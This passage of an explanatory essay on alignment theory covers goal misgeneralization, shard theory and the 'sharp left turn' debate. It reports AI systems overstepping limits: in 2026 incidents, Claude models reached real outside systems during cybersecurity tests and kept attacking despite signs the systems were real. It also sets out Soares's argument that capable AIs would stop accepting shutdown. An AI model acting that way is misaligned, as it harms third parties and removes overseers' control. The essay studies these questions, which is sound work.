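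The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Features of the first goal stayed attractive after the second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second goal's new feature gained less appeal than it otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

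Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until the goal is worth a fixed amount. In the simplest case, where all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

w_new = w + φ · (v − φ·w) / |φ|²

where

- w is the list of feature values before this stage of training;
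- φ has a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for every other feature;
- v is the value at which training stops.

Suppose v is 4 and all values start at zero.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, red is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, so red and ring need only one point each. The ring ends up worth half what it would have been without the earlier training. This imaginary agent values a red cross at 5 and a red ring at 4, so it would usually choose its old goal over the one it trained on most recently.

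The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for agents confusing some features with each other. It used 57 settings shared across 298 agents (the 108 plus others that trained with distracting objects) and predicted preferences better than a version that used only the last stage of training. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two.

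The persistence of early goals supports shard theory's view that values build up from an agent's history of reward. The model's success also modestly supports the seventh claim, because it shows that researchers can predict values from a description of training in a toy setting. The support for strong path dependence is weaker, because a version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted nearly as well as the full one. Order therefore explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Shape generally mattered more than color, which Brown and Young attribute to the type of network they used, contrary to the claim that architecture matters little. Langosco and colleagues' agent, by contrast, favored color over shape when it chose the yellow gem.

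The consistent rankings don't show that an agent has a single goal rather than a set of shards. They are also what one would expect if each feature had its own separate influence and the influences added up, because sums of fixed numbers can always be ranked. The experiment also varied the objects and the mazes but little else, so it could easily have missed shards that switch on and off with context. Each agent trained only once, with one architecture and one learning algorithm.

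### A language model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a distraction of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model saw a grid written as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key.

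Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. That would fit shard theory well, since the association's influence depends on a key being present and the prompt's goal usually outweighs it. But the researchers did not trace the association to any past reward, and a language model could also learn it from text.

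The researchers also trained classifiers to read the model's internal representation of the grid, which was imprecise. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid that the classifiers recovered. Many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. This makes goal misgeneralization hard to identify from behavior alone, because an agent that has the right goal but is mistaken about its surroundings can appear to have the wrong goal. The evidence from the classifiers is only correlational, though, and when they edited the model's activity in a single layer, its choice of moves didn't change.

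### Training on the worst cases

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) looked for a training method that prevents the problem. Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in only one level in a thousand. If each level is worth at most one point, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average, which may be too small a loss for training to ever correct.

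The alternative is to minimize regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got there. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose only levels where the cheese is somewhere else, and the loss rises from 0.001 to as much as a full point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin ε of the lowest possible also comes within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. (This version of the proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.)

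Real training methods only approximate this. In two of the three grid worlds tested, ordinary training produced the wrong behavior until about 10% of levels separated the true goal from its stand-in. In the world where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% of levels separated the two. When the most flexible adversary could calculate regret exactly, it worked in all three worlds, even when such levels were as rare as one in 100,000. But when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. High scores were hard to get by chance in the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

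The guarantee limits how much reward an agent loses, whether the agent is a planner, a bundle of habits or a collection of shards. But it covers only situations that developers can generate in training, and it holds only if the reward is correct in the rare cases where pursuing the true goal and pursuing its proxy lead to different behavior. Shard theorists doubt that anyone can write such a reward for human values, so they would rather learn to predict what values an imperfect reward produces.

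## The sharp left turn: do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

Training on worst cases protects an agent only in situations that developers can generate in advance. In 2022, Soares predicted that AI systems would eventually face situations very different from these. He expects some team to build an AI that generalizes well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He expects its alignment to fail at the same time, because he thinks capabilities generalize further than alignment. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

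His argument has four steps:

1. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. The lessons share a simple logical structure, just as sums about apples and sums about coins share the rules of arithmetic.
2. Capability therefore has an attractor. Training that pushes a system far enough will tend to lead it to the same general way of thinking.
3. That way of thinking works for almost any objective, so the objective is a free parameter. Nothing comparable pulls it towards what developers want.
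4. Surviving is useful for almost any objective, and a capable system will act on that. Trained restraints, such as accepting shutdown, are more like reflexes, and the system's reasoning will override them.

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. It teaches the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. Both lessons seem to work. He predicts that after the sharp left turn, the AI will still avoid wishful thinking because this helps it reach its goals, but will stop accepting shutdown because that would keep it from reaching them.

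### Why capability and alignment might differ

Soares in effect treats capability as a general algorithm, like the carrying rule in addition, and alignment as a set of heuristics. If networks learn only narrow heuristics, the first step of his argument is doubtful, because training may never produce a general way of thinking. Capabilities would then break down in unfamiliar situations, much as alignment does.

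But a network that learns a general algorithm for capability doesn't necessarily learn only heuristics for alignment. "Do what the operators want" is also a short rule, and a system could apply it in situations that nobody foresaw. Soares needs to explain why training would find a general algorithm for capability but not for alignment.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a reason based on how errors get corrected. Suppose a model has picked up a false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually start with 2. When it uses such an answer to model a suspension bridge, the results don't make sense, so it can trace the mistake and ignore the rule next time. Now suppose flawed training data has taught a model to be nice but also to make people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices this desire, it will judge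 it by the values it already has, with no failed calculation to show that the desire is wrong.

The essay adds that developers can teach capability by accident. If they meant to train a model on weather data but gave it Spanish Wikipedia, it would still learn something useful. By contrast, a badly designed reward meant to teach good values may teach the wrong ones.

This version of the asymmetry depends less on how networks perform their skills, because a system made of heuristics could also discard the ones that fail, as long as it can detect failure and learn from it. The essay concedes that a model might want the values its trainers intended, in which case it would treat a mismatch as a mistake to fix. Developers would first have to instill that desire strongly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions.

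### The lesson of human evolution

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that passed on more of their genes, and gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do so. When humans became able to reason about genes, they didn't adopt spreading them as a goal, and they invented condoms. They also reached the Moon, although their ancestors had never been selected for building rockets.

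*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the human leap to a bottleneck that AI training lacks. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. What other animals learn is lost when they die, but humans pass some of their learning on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

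On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the leap came when their learning began to accumulate across generations. AI developers can't get a similar leap this way, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of splitting it among millions of short-lived learners.

Pope also rejects the comparison between human values and goal misgeneralization. He argues that a modern child's brain learns from scratch in modern surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs on different data. Comparing them therefore doesn't show what one trained system does when its surroundings change.

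Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, either because AIs do AI research or because they gather their own training data, but he expects alignment to survive this in most cases. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven capability advances, and expects no advance to ruin any technique, though some techniques would need ordinary engineering to adapt. The main exception is interpretability, which depends on a network's internal structure. He considers self-gathered data riskier than new architectures, since a model gets its values largely from data.

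These were predictions, and Pope urged researchers to test them. One critic replied that his examples were small advances, and that the danger comes from large ones. Pope's argument greatly weakens the case from evolution, but it doesn't answer the point about error correction, which doesn't depend on evolution.

### Is it easier to judge than to act?

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that the asymmetry runs the other way, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Millidge gives five reasons:

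- Reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, are often just a small addition to a large network, yet they work well.
- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad. Acting under uncertainty has no such shortcut.
- Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one.
- People rarely get into trouble by mistaking a bad situation for a good one. More often they don't know what they want or can't achieve it.
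- Young children know what they want long before they can get it.

If this is right, alignment could be as general as capability. A person can oppose making a dangerous virus without knowing how to make one, and an AI could likewise have preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do.

Soares would accept much of this. He expects models to answer moral questions well but says this won't reassure him, because knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. Humans, for example, understand what evolution selected them for and don't care about it. Millidge's argument works best for an AI that plans using a separate component to evaluate outcomes, and Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to instill values in agents that also act from habit. Trained networks may not contain such a component. In the Sokoban network, the same activity served as both the plan and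 its score. Millidge also warns that a system optimizing hard against a reward model may find outcomes that the model wrongly scores as good.

### Autonomy and supervision

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks each side is right about a different kind of AI. He divides intellectual progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can do all three. When Byrnes wrote, he thought public AI models could generate ideas but depended on people for most of the selecting and building.

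While people stay involved in this way, they can say what they want each time a discovery creates new options. Alignment can then keep up, as Pope and Millidge expect. An AI that does all three alone will keep creating options and concepts that its training never covered. It will still correct its beliefs by comparing them with what happens, but it will have no equivalent check on its values.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy. He instead imagines a designer who gives humans sensible drives, such as a taste for sweet food, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago and then leaves. She returns to find ice cream, contraception and people exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Human brains have hardly changed, but humans have transformed their surroundings, so their old drives now produce behavior she never planned. This analogy avoids Pope's objection about wasted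 learning, because the designer chooses the drives deliberately, as developers choose rewards. But she is away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch and intervene. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects people to build AIs that work without close supervision, though he doubts the change will happen within a single training run.

### Would an agent keep its shards?

Soares and Turner disagreed about what an agent would do with its values once it could reflect on them. Turner had sketched a way to train an AI that values diamonds. The AI would face harder and harder tasks, from walking across a room to winning chess games, and each success would bring it near a diamond and earn it a reward.

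Soares objected that tasks hard enough to make the agent intelligent would also reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent might also come to value glittering objects, or being close to diamonds. When it reflected on these conflicting influences, small differences in how it resolved them could determine which ones survived. He gave the example of people who enjoy mocking their opponents but feel slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but they may side with the unease when they think it over.

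Turner replied that an agent motivated mainly by diamonds would foresee that losing this value leads to fewer diamonds, so it would reject any plan that removed it. He expected other shards to survive alongside the diamond shard. He agreed that getting the diamond shard to form properly would be hard. He also agreed that a shard has a good chance of surviving only if it is active during reflection, not just in the situations that formed it.

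Which view is more plausible depends on that last condition. One commenter compared many shards to an urge to eat ice cream on sight, which people plan around without treating it as a value. If an AI's restraints are like this urge, the parts of the AI that plan will work around them, much as Soares predicts. If the intended value shapes the planning, Turner's reply is strong. But his reasoning applies equally to a slightly wrong value, since an agent that valued glittering objects would also reject plans to remove that value.

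### Do models fail consistently?

An AI that takes a sharp left turn is dangerous because it pursues the wrong objective consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether current models fail in this consistent way. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each answer four times.

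| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as its own survival. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

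Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of these attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger versions reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

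Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue that optimizers are hard to produce through training because they are extremely rare among possible systems of this kind. RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) includes a reply that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them.

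The evidence about goals is indirect. A model that gives five different answers to a chemistry question probably doesn't know the answer, which is weak evidence of what it would pursue if it were competent. A chess player may choose different moves in the same position on different days while trying to win every time. Error-incoherence is also a share of the error, not an amount, so Model C has the highest possible score even though it is never off by more than 1. As RobertM points out, a superhuman system that almost never failed could score as highly incoherent.

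RobertM also objects that the paper emphasizes the cases where larger models were less consistent, even though most experiments showed no change or the opposite. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

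The finding about longer reasoning still matters for the sharp left turn because it shows that a model doesn't automatically stay on course through a long task. But when Hägele and colleagues averaged several o4-mini attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is rarely possible for actions that can't be undone, though other kinds of error correction may help. The researchers also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake could come to dominate as models improve and pursue the wrong target more accurately.

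### The evidence in late 2026

By late 2026, AI had proved several mathematical statements that people had failed to prove for decades. This supports Soares's claim that capability can go far beyond anything people have demonstrated. It is weaker evidence for a sudden leap across all fields, because a model can use software to check with certainty whether a formal proof is correct, and Byrnes had stressed that law, philosophy and military strategy have no such check.

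The evidence about alignment is less dramatic. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found that models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and recklessly continued with the task when this could cause harm. It found no concealment, no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task.

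Soares's side can point out that the models' skills carried over to an unplanned situation better than their restraint did. When researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's testing before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe.

The models' beliefs here were biased in favor of continuing, which fits his argument less well, because he predicted that training against wishful thinking would generalize. The difference may be that a false rule about logarithms gets in the way of the task, so the model has a reason to correct it, whereas a false belief that the systems are simulated lets the task go on.

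Pope's side can point out that the models didn't develop new objectives or turn against their developers, and that further training seems to have helped. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate means for real situations. Claude Opus 4.7, which was involved in another incident, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorization. Shard theory would predict this kind of restraint, which depends on cues in the situation.

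The incidents don't look much like a hot mess either. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models kept working on their assigned exercise. In one incident, four separate runs attacked the same target. Another model stopped when it realized that the systems were real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the episode.

Soares wrote in 2022 that he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't specify the thresholds and expected to recognize them only when he saw them. Proving mathematical statements that people had failed to prove for decades is a reasonable candidate. On Byrnes's account, that would not be enough, because the test comes when an AI can judge and build on its own ideas in fields where no software can check them.
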